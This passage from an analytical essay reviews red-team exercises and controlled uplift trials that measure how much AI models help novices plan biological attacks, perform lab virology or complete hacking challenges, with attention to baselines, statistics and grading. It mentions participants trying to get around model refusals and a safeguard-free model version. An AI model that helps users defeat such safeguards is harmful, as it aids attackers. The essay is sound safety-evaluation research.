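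The way organisers choose whom to invite adds to this problem. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* points out that some research identifies experts by their credentials or reputation among peers, which can reward coherent reasoning that has no link to results. Their example is an astrologer, who may reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without predicting anything. Penetration testers and virologists are clearly able to do their own jobs, but that ability is not a record of predicting how beginners fare.

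### Errors in both directions

Some biases make estimates too low and others make them too high, so multiplying every estimate by a standard factor would make some of them worse. For example, two panels might estimate a task that takes a beginner 200 hours. The first panel knows the solution well and says 100 hours, while the second has professional-quality work in mind and says 300. Doubling both estimates would correct the first but raise the second to 600 hours, three times the actual time.

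Estimates also err in both directions when compared with measured results. Virologists thought novices would do much better than they did, while lawyers, bankers and consultants overestimated how long office tasks take. One person can make several errors at once, so an estimate may be nearly right because two large errors cancel out. In the table, "too easy" means an estimate with too few hours, too little skill or too high a chance of success. Such an estimate makes the uplift from AI look smaller than it is.

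| Bias | Likely error in the pre-AI estimate | Strength of evidence | Tested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | too easy | many experiments with a modest average effect and mixed replications; little on hours | explaining alternatives helps somewhat; warnings have mostly failed |
| Misremembering work without AI | unclear | indirect | unknown |
| Curse of knowledge | too easy | good for predicting others' judgements; thinner for beginners' times | trading halved it; feedback, recalling one's own learning and lists of beginners' problems failed |
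| Beginners' pessimism after a first try | too hard | six experiments on consumer products | unknown |
| Taking one's own training as the only route | too hard | indirect, from trainee teachers | unknown |
| Gaining status from difficulty | too hard, if it exists | conjecture | unknown |
| Assuming professional standards | too hard | conjecture that fits one timing study | unknown |
| Planning fallacy | too easy | good for one's own projects; doubtful for other people's | relating past experience to the prediction |
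| Anchoring | towards the supplied figure | strong in general; hard to detect in panels on AI risk | payment for accuracy failed |
| Selection of participants | either | plausible, with no measured direction | seed questions can find better estimators, if their skill carries over |

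## Red-team exercises judged by experts

Researchers can give people a task and see what they do, instead of asking practitioners to imagine how a beginner would cope with it. For biological weapons, participants playing attackers usually only write a plan, which experts then grade. If some participants can use the internet but not AI, their grades provide a baseline for people without AI.

In an early exercise, students with no scientific training in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe the exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* and conclude that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But the study involved only 9 to 12 students and,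 as Peppin and colleagues point out, didn't compare the chatbots with what people could find online.

### Teams with only the internet

In summer 2023, RAND added the missing comparison between teams with and without a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) randomly assigned twelve teams of three researchers to four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks to write their plans, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless and fully achievable).

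Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its grades for biological and operational feasibility, which penalises a plan that is weak in one of them. Grades of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two grades of 3 give 3.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). On RAND's scale, a 3 means significant flaws that require substantial revision, and a 4 means multiple flaws that need additional effort. The four internet-only plans scored between 2.99 and 4.32. They averaged higher on biology (4.13) than on operations (3.06), which is surprising if biological knowledge is the main obstacle. But different experts graded biology and operations, and the security experts who graded operations may have been stricter.

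Low scores may reflect the difficulty of planning an attack, but Mouton and colleagues also suggest that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or that the design of the exercise got in their way. The lowest-scoring internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario.

The exercise provides no baseline for how novices perform without a language model. RAND wanted every regular team to include someone with relevant biology experience, and the three extra teams that lacked this experience all had a model. Two of these extra teams, made up of people with operational experience, scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest scores of the fifteen teams. The third, whose members were highly experienced with language models, had the highest score, 5.24.

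Mouton and colleagues attribute that high score mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature, not to the model, so it may be close to what the same people would have achieved with the internet alone. The grading was also more lenient, as only four experts assessed the plan and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With half a point taken off, the plan would still rank second. Three teams are a very small sample, but their results suggest that "no biology background" is a poor guide to what people can plan in several weeks.

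### Experts and students without AI

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 PhD biologists with laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Graders marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4.

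GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its refusals, so these figures don't show that experts benefit more from AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues list the uplift in OpenAI's GPT-4 study as 1.15. If that ratio covers both students and experts, people without GPT-4 must have averaged about 4 out of 10 for accuracy or completeness. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised students to the level of experts who didn't have it, so expertise probably made a difference on those tasks. Expertise made little difference to speed, since the median expert finished all five tasks in 3.03 hours and the median student in 3.16. GPT-4 didn't make either group faster. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by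 how much dangerous information was already easy to find online.

The student scores are probably too high as a baseline for novices. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. Another error pushes the scores down. People who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find, while language models tend to produce long answers. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the apparent improvement may come from how much people wrote rather than how much they knew.

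OpenAI took more care than most to keep AI out of the control arm. It disqualified anyone in that arm who used generative AI, including AI features in search engines, and a proctor watched the experts' screens. The control arm therefore reasonably approximates work without AI, though participants used the internet as it was at the time of the study, not as it was in 2021.

### Whether GPT-4's effect was significant

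OpenAI reported that none of the differences between people with and without GPT-4 was statistically significant. It had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups of participants, for a total of 50 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three of these would look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If it counted all 50, the threshold fell to 0.001.

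According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that. In a study of this size, with 25 people in each arm, an effect of 0.7 standard deviations would pass the usual threshold nearly 80% of the time but the stricter one less than 25% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that corrections like this can hide real risks, and that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results. OpenAI makes a similar point about the harm of missing a danger in its own discussion. The counterargument is that researchers who choose a measure after seeing the results can often find one that looks significant. But total accuracy is an obvious main measure, so the footnote is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 helped a little.

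A study can also find no significant difference when a real one exists. Mouton and colleagues say their exercise could have detected a change of about one point on the 9-point scale, and that they would have needed about ten times as many teams to detect the 0.22-point difference they observed. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered both studies too limited to be conclusive. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter instead of whether it differs from zero.

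### Anthropic's planning trials

RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reports that AI models mostly scored below expert level on biology benchmarks in early 2023 and have since clearly passed expert level on most of them. By mid-2026, Anthropic thought its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The scores of people who had only the internet don't depend on the model, so they don't go out of date in the same way.

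In May 2025, Anthropic described a planning trial in its system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic calls the participants novices, but its description of the trial doesn't say how much expertise a novice could have. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

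People with only the internet scored 25% ± 13% on average, compared with 42% ± 11% for those with Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for those with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53, respectively. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this result with RAND's and attributes the difference to better models. Better models probably explain most of the difference, but the two exercises also used different participants, time limits and scales. Anthropic's participants had models without safeguards, while RAND's teams lost time to refusals.

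The small control group makes the uplift very uncertain. Anthropic doesn't explain what the "± 13%" on the baseline means. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the true baseline could be between 12% and 38%, which would put Opus 4's uplift between 1.7x and 5.3x even if the model's own score were exact. If it is the standard deviation between participants, the baseline range narrows to roughly 15% to 35%, but the uplift could still be between 1.8x and 4.2x.

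Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The uncertainty in the baseline is therefore enough to put Opus 4 on either side of the 2.8 threshold. Anthropic sensibly judged that Opus 4's measured uplift of 2.53 was too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

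No model could have reached the upper threshold of fivefold uplift, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score is only four times that. RAND's scale allows even less measurable uplift, since the maximum score of 9 is only about 2.6 times the baseline of 3.52. For an earlier model, Anthropic had set the threshold at an average score of 80% in the group with AI, according to a discussion of *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. That threshold can be reached, but it doesn't measure uplift because it doesn't take the baseline into account.

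Few other developers have published such trials. In *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with such a trial, though OpenAI and Meta had run earlier exercises. Meta's exercise, on planning chemical or biological attacks, found no significant uplift, but Vaccaro and colleagues report that Meta disclosed neither the sample size nor the scores.

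Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two successors. In the first, biologists with PhD-level training but no experience with biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Participants | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
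|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the card, reports that six biologists with access to only the internet averaged about 27% of the available points. Novices scored 25% in 2025, but on different tasks with different rubrics, so the similar scores don't show that a PhD is useless for this work.

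The table also suggests that a trial's conditions can affect its results. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four. With groups of ten, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Grades as expert estimates

In all these exercises, an expert who grades a plan is estimating whether it would work. Judging a beginner's plan is easier than estimating whether a beginner could make one, because the grader can read the plan. But nobody carries out the plans, so nobody can check the grades against results the way Cooke's method checks experts against seed questions.

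The way an exercise is graded can change its result. Anthropic first reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric, although the model and apparently the participants' plans were the same. Vaccaro and colleagues list the first figure as statistically significant and the second as not significant.

A stricter grader can also change the uplift, even when applying the same standard to both groups. If Deloitte had taken another 10 percentage points off every plan in the 2025 trial, the control group would have scored 15% and the Opus 4 group 53%. The uplift would have risen from about 2.5 to 3.5, although the difference between the groups would have stayed at 38 points. Comparing two groups cancels some of the graders' errors, but the baseline score contains them in full.

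Little has been published on how well graders agree. Mouton and colleagues say that their eight experts mostly agreed from the start and that discussion changed the scores only modestly, but they give no statistic for agreement. Scores fell by an average of more than half a point after discussion, which is more than twice the gap between teams with and without a model. The expert who had given a plan the lowest score spoke first, which may have led the others to lower their scores. The experts met in person, so they lacked the anonymity that a Delphi study normally provides.

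At OpenAI, a second expert confirmed the first one's marks, which is weaker evidence of reliability than two experts marking separately. Anthropic's 2025 card gives no agreement figure for the planning trial. For a separate test of 33 questions about biological weapons, also graded by outside experts with rubrics, it reports "low scoring reliability due to human grading".

Many of the experts also came from one company. Peppin and colleagues noticed that the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific was involved in most of the early studies. It supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of the eight graders. For OpenAI, it wrote the tasks and rubrics and graded the answers. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and graded Anthropic's trial the following year. If these specialists expect too much or too little of a workable plan, the same error could affect several of the baselines.

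Partial marks are hard to convert into a chance of success. Every participant in Anthropic's 2025 trial made at least one critical error, with or without AI. If such an error would have stopped the plan, everyone's chance of success was zero, and the ratio between the two groups' chances is undefined. The reported uplift of 2.53 instead compares how much of the rubric each group got right. That is useful for tracking progress, but a plan with 63% of the points isn't two and a half times as likely to work as one with 25%.

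Sometimes graders also have to estimate the baseline. In Anthropic's second 2026 exercise, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and several outside experts judged how feasible each plan was and how much the model had contributed. Anthropic reports no group without AI, so graders had to imagine what the same biologist would have written without the model, which is the same question that practitioners answer in surveys. The graders judged no plan to be both highly dependent on the model and likely to succeed.

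The same card describes an exercise in which more than a dozen specialists used the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A 1 meant help comparable to a junior specialist's with one or two years' experience, and a 4 meant insights that few experts in the world could provide. The median rating was 2, which meant specific help that saves an expert meaningful time. Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. People who miss those errors will overrate the model's help.

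### What exercises record and leave out

Exercises record what people did instead of relying on what experts expect them to do, as surveys do. RAND logged the teams' conversations with the models and interviewed the teams, and found that some gave up on the model and returned to Google, while others lost time checking its answers. One team based its operational plan on mistaken biology. Estimates of effort can easily leave out such setbacks.

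OpenAI recorded which websites people visited and found that some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it. An expert who imagines "a student with AI" would be unlikely to account for that. Records of people working without AI could be just as useful for baselines, since they show where people get stuck and how long they search before giving up. But the published results are mostly average scores, with very little about how the internet-only participants spent their time.

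All these exercises were short. Even RAND's teams had at most 240 hours of work between them, and OpenAI's participants had five hours each. Real attackers could spend months on a plan, learn from specialists or recruit new members, so the scores probably underestimate what a persistent group could plan without AI. RAND also barred its teams from using printed sources, the dark web and non-English material.

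Safety rules restrict what the exercises can measure. OpenAI gave each task a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a working method. The scores therefore measure how well people researched separate stages, but not whether they could join those stages into a plan. OpenAI also limited the number of participants, partly so that fewer people would learn dangerous information, and the small sample made the baseline less precise.

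The participants also had different motives from an attacker. They were taking part in research and risked nothing if their plan was bad. An attacker might work much harder, but might also be too afraid of arrest to ask for advice or order equipment. Researchers can't recreate that fear, and graders can only guess how much it would affect a plan.

Finally, the exercises graded written plans that nobody had to carry out. A plan with four critical errors would fail if followed exactly, but someone carrying it out might notice and correct them. A plan that satisfied every grader could still fail because its author lacked the manual skill to carry it out. A plan's score therefore measures only part of the skill barrier, and how large a part depends partly on how much tacit knowledge matters, which is disputed. Trials that score completed work can measure more of the barrier, at least for tasks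 that are safe to complete.

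## Controlled trials that measure completed tasks

An uplift trial directly measures how often beginners complete a task without AI, rather than relying on estimates, because its control group attempts the task. The resulting baseline applies only to the people, tools and time limit of that trial. Three recent studies measured such baselines: one in a biology laboratory, one on hacking challenges and one on biology problems solved at a computer.

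### How often novices succeeded without AI

In summer 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who reported the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, counted people as novices if they had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time.

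Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site told them what to produce but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

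With only the internet, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did.

Five successes don't determine a rate very precisely. One standard range, the 95% Wilson interval, contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.066 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/76)

Solving this for *p* gives 2.8% to 14.5%, or between one novice in 35 and one in seven. Suppose a later trial found that 30% of similar novices succeeded with better AI. The uplift would be 4.6-fold if the baseline is 6.6%, but it could be anywhere from about twofold to elevenfold given the interval. Estimating the baseline to within two percentage points would take about 590 people in the control arm alone.

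Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had to assume success rates to decide how many people to recruit. They based these rates on expert advice and pilot tests.

| Core task | Assumed without AI | Observed without AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

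The assumption for growing cells was almost exactly right, while the other two were more than three times too high. Hong and colleagues nevertheless describe the success with cells as much higher than anticipated. Since they had assumed 53% themselves, they are presumably comparing the result with the common view that people can learn this work only from a mentor.

Multiplying the three success rates observed without AI gives 1.2%, less than a fifth of the share who completed all three tasks. This is because the same people tended to succeed at all the tasks, and nobody could attempt the virus before succeeding with the cells. Even if a panel had estimated each rate perfectly, multiplying its estimates would have produced a baseline that was far too low. Hong and colleagues did allow for some correlation between tasks, which raised their figure from 13% to 18.8%.

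The 6.6% is probably higher than it would be for someone attempting the whole project alone, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. The participants were also an able group. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, where 100 is the norm, and in the control arm people with higher scores were more likely to succeed with the cells.

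Other features lowered the rate. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice, and Hong and colleagues counted people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Leaving them out raises the baseline to 5 of 64, or 7.8%. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, the researchers cut the yield required for the virus task to a fifth of the original figure because they had supplied only small amounts of one material. With the original requirement, the baseline would have been the same or lower.

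### Where AI helped and where it misled

The trial can't show that AI made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants can change a result when so few succeed, and two more successes would have put the AI arm ahead. Because success was rarer than Hong and colleagues had planned for, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

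Single tasks gave clearer signs of help. People with AI succeeded with the cells about six days sooner on average. More of them succeeded, too, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the estimated uplift on a typical task was 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. They also report that the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would give, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed all the earlier ones.

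Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Neither group had worked under both conditions. Developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect even though they had worked both with and without it.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. An expert who imagines that novices without AI would read textbooks may therefore underestimate how much they can learn from the internet alone.

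A later analysis changed the explanation for many of the failures. In the DNA task, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the AI arm requested the right materials but only 12 then completed the task, which suggested that most of the others lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, checked these records against participants' laboratory notebooks.

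Many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people who had requested any materials used a wrong combination, and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the manual stage. Since 12 did, the success rate at that stage could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the manual work.

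AI was responsible for some of the wrong choices. SecureBio's Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This fits SecureBio's earlier argument that people overrate tacit knowledge, but the recount uses what participants wrote down at the time. It doesn't change the control arm's baseline of 14 successes in 76. It shows how easily an expert could see a low success rate and attribute it to the wrong part of the skill barrier.

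### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of this trial are the closest thing to a direct test of practitioners' baseline estimates on work that resembles a harmful task. Parry and colleagues collected them after the trial began but before the forecasters knew the results. The table also includes the planning assumptions Hong and colleagues made before the trial started. The last column is the second forecast divided by the first.

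| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Allowing for sampling error, the forecasters as a group may have been about right about novices without AI, since their overall median of 12% lies inside the 2.8% to 14.5% interval. The virologists' 30% and the planners' 18.8% lie above it. For the AI arm, the same calculation gives 2.0% to 12.6%, and every forecast in the table is above that range. The group therefore forecast the baseline much better than it forecast what AI would add.

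The virologists made the largest error about the baseline but implied the smallest uplift, closest to the result. They expected novices to do well anyway, which left AI less to add. Someone who checked only their uplift estimate would have concluded that they understood novices best. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individual virologists believed.)

The virologists' baseline forecasts differed from everyone else's, but there were only 17 virologists, so the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Still, when Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, no virologists placed in the top 15, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. That fits the curse of knowledge, though it may also reflect the superforecasters' practice at giving numerical estimates.

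DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied forecasts for 100 research projects and found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. However, the average forecast predicted well which effects would be large. These findings concern treatment effects, so they apply more to forecasts of uplift than to forecasts of what people achieve without help.

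Learning the results changed the forecasters' opinions about danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They also expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

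Active Site's trial appears to be the only one of the three studies with published expert forecasts. Forecasts of one trial by 77 people can't establish how well virologists forecast in general.

### Baselines for written problems and hacking challenges

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that need no laboratory. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

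Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the success rate rose only about 3.5-fold. The 4.16 figure appears to be a ratio of odds, because multiplying the odds at 5% (1 to 19) by 4.16 gives a chance of 18%, close to the reported accuracy.

The study is unusual in also measuring experts without AI, which gives a direct view of the skill barrier on the same questions.

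| Question set | Novices without AI | Experts without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| Molecular biology | not given | 32.5% | 25.3% |

In virology, experts scored more than four times as high as unaided novices. The true gap may be wider, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but scored lower than the experts on molecular biology.

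The lowest novice scores may partly reflect guessing. In these three sets, a correct answer meant identifying every true statement among four to ten. Someone choosing at random would get 6% of questions right with four statements and 0.1% with ten, so it is hard to tell how much ability a score of 5% represents. Novices also had little idea when they were wrong. Those without AI who said they were 100% confident averaged about 35%.

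On one coding task, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the key scientific paper for the task, and they think this removed most of what AI could have contributed. The task also had other problems, including incomplete instructions. But if their explanation is right, much of the difficulty of such work is finding the right source, and an expert who takes that source for granted will overestimate how well novices would do without AI.

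These results came from AI models of the same generation as those in Active Site's laboratory study. Novices' baselines were about 5% on the biology questions and 6.6% in the laboratory. AI more than tripled the first and had no measurable effect on the second. A baseline for answering biology questions therefore can't replace a baseline for laboratory work, even when the two are similar.

For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave them three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from start to finish. Half of the participants had AI. RAND's summary separates novices from "technical" participants but doesn't give the cut-off.

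Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the trial's estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. The summary doesn't give the completion rates behind these differences, so we can't express them as ratios. For novices, an increase from 10% to 28% would be a 2.8-fold uplift, while an increase from 50% to 68% would be less than 1.4-fold.

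Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Such comparisons exclude people who didn't finish. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, but slowly, their times would raise the AI group's average and make AI look less helpful than it was.

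Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, apparently by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. A baseline for a whole attack doesn't show these early obstacles, because it counts someone who gives up in the first hour the same as someone who fails at the last step. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, so the trial measured the models with their safeguards on.

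### Why uplift results expire

RAND's finding of little uplift was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs by itself, using the models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the participants had failed to solve in eight hours. The total cost was under $20.

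The retest had no group of novices, so it isn't a second uplift trial. The researchers ran the agent themselves, using plain instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. We can reasonably infer that a novice could have done the same. One model also used progress that another had left on a target system, so not every solution started from scratch. None of the challenges had a defender trying to stop the attack.

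A new AI model changes only what people achieve with AI, so the 2025 control arm's near-total failure on the harder attacks is still informative. That failure now implies a very large uplift instead of almost none. If the baseline really is close to zero, this is the case Vaccaro and colleagues thought deserved the closest scrutiny.

The AI arm can change during a trial. Participants in Active Site's AI arm gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks, so their 5.2% doesn't reflect any single model. New models don't affect the control arm's 6.6%. One co-author, writing for METR (2026), says that four leading models came out while the trial ran, and that novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement beforehand. Later trials can compare their results with the control arm's measured rate instead of an estimate.

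Reusing an old control arm can bias the result. Random assignment makes the two groups in one trial alike apart from AI, but it can't do this for people recruited in different years. If a 2027 trial attracts keener students or provides better equipment, a comparison with the 2025 control arm will count those advantages as uplift. Such advantages are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in RAND's retest, but they could easily explain a twofold one.

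A control result from 2025 also doesn't measure how hard the task was in 2021, the date in OpenAI's threshold. The participants had the videos, forums and articles of 2025, some of which other people may have made with AI. Every participant in Active Site's trial had also received four hours of training in AI before random assignment. The control group's 6.6% is probably close to the pre-AI baseline but not identical to it.

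### Substitute tasks, low success rates and short trials

In July and August 2025, RAND researchers interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of this kind (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the studies concerned misuse by an attacker. The interviewees worried about how well safe tasks represent dangerous ones. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, asked who would care about the measured uplift if the tasks weren't realistic.

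Another pointed out that researchers have to restrict a study to one route to study anything at all, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't show whether there is uplift on others. The same limit applies to baselines, because novices might do better if they could choose their own route. Paskov and colleagues add that researchers can't recruit malicious people and must use students or professionals instead.

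Very low success rates cause a separate problem called a floor effect. When almost everyone fails, a trial can't distinguish a task that one in 50 novices could do from one that only one in 5,000 could. If none of the 78 people in a control arm succeeds, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. For a rare attack with terrible consequences, the difference between 4% and 0.02% may be what matters most. Counting intermediate steps shows more about where people get stuck, but it doesn't show how often they would complete the whole task.

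A trial's baseline also depends partly on its length. In Active Site's control arm, half the participants had completed the cell task only after about 45 of the 53 days available for it. Had the trial ended two weeks earlier, the baseline for that task would have been below 50%. Participants had even less time for the virus task, which opened later. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer, so the 6.6% is best read as what novices achieve in eight weeks. Someone with a year and no deadline might do considerably better.

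Longer trials take money and organisation. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,000 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. METR's author thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost, and wants a new trial about every six months. Trials with expert teams would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

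### Keeping AI out of the control arm

A control arm measures the baseline only if its members don't use AI, and anyone with a phone can get it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that cheating should be a much greater problem in these trials than in medicine, because a patient who doesn't receive an experimental drug usually can't get it elsewhere.

If people in the control arm secretly use AI, the measured baseline will be too high and the measured uplift too low. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it. If a fifth of the control arm uses AI and gets the full benefit, 16% of the control arm will succeed, and the measured uplift will fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold.

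Active Site provided the computers, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and blocked email and messaging. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion, though participants may have underreported their use. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. Their platform recorded every use of its own AI models, but they can't rule out that participants used other models. They argue that most of the people answering the written questions had little reason to cheat, since they were on-site staff paid by the hour without bonuses.

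Rewarding success makes participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Researchers in the interviews suggested an amnesty period after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty. Long, realistic trials are the most vulnerable to these problems because they give participants more time to cheat and more chances to share what they have learned.

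Researchers also disagree about what tools or help a control arm should have. Some of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed allowed only basic internet search, while others provided other software or even human experts. Now that search engines show AI-written answers, researchers who want a baseline without AI have to remove features that most people see every day. If they leave those features in, each new trial measures only what AI has added since the last one. One interviewee compared this to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly getting hotter. For example, three trials that each found a 1.5-fold uplift over the previous year's tools would look unremarkable individually but would together amount to a 3.4-fold increase.

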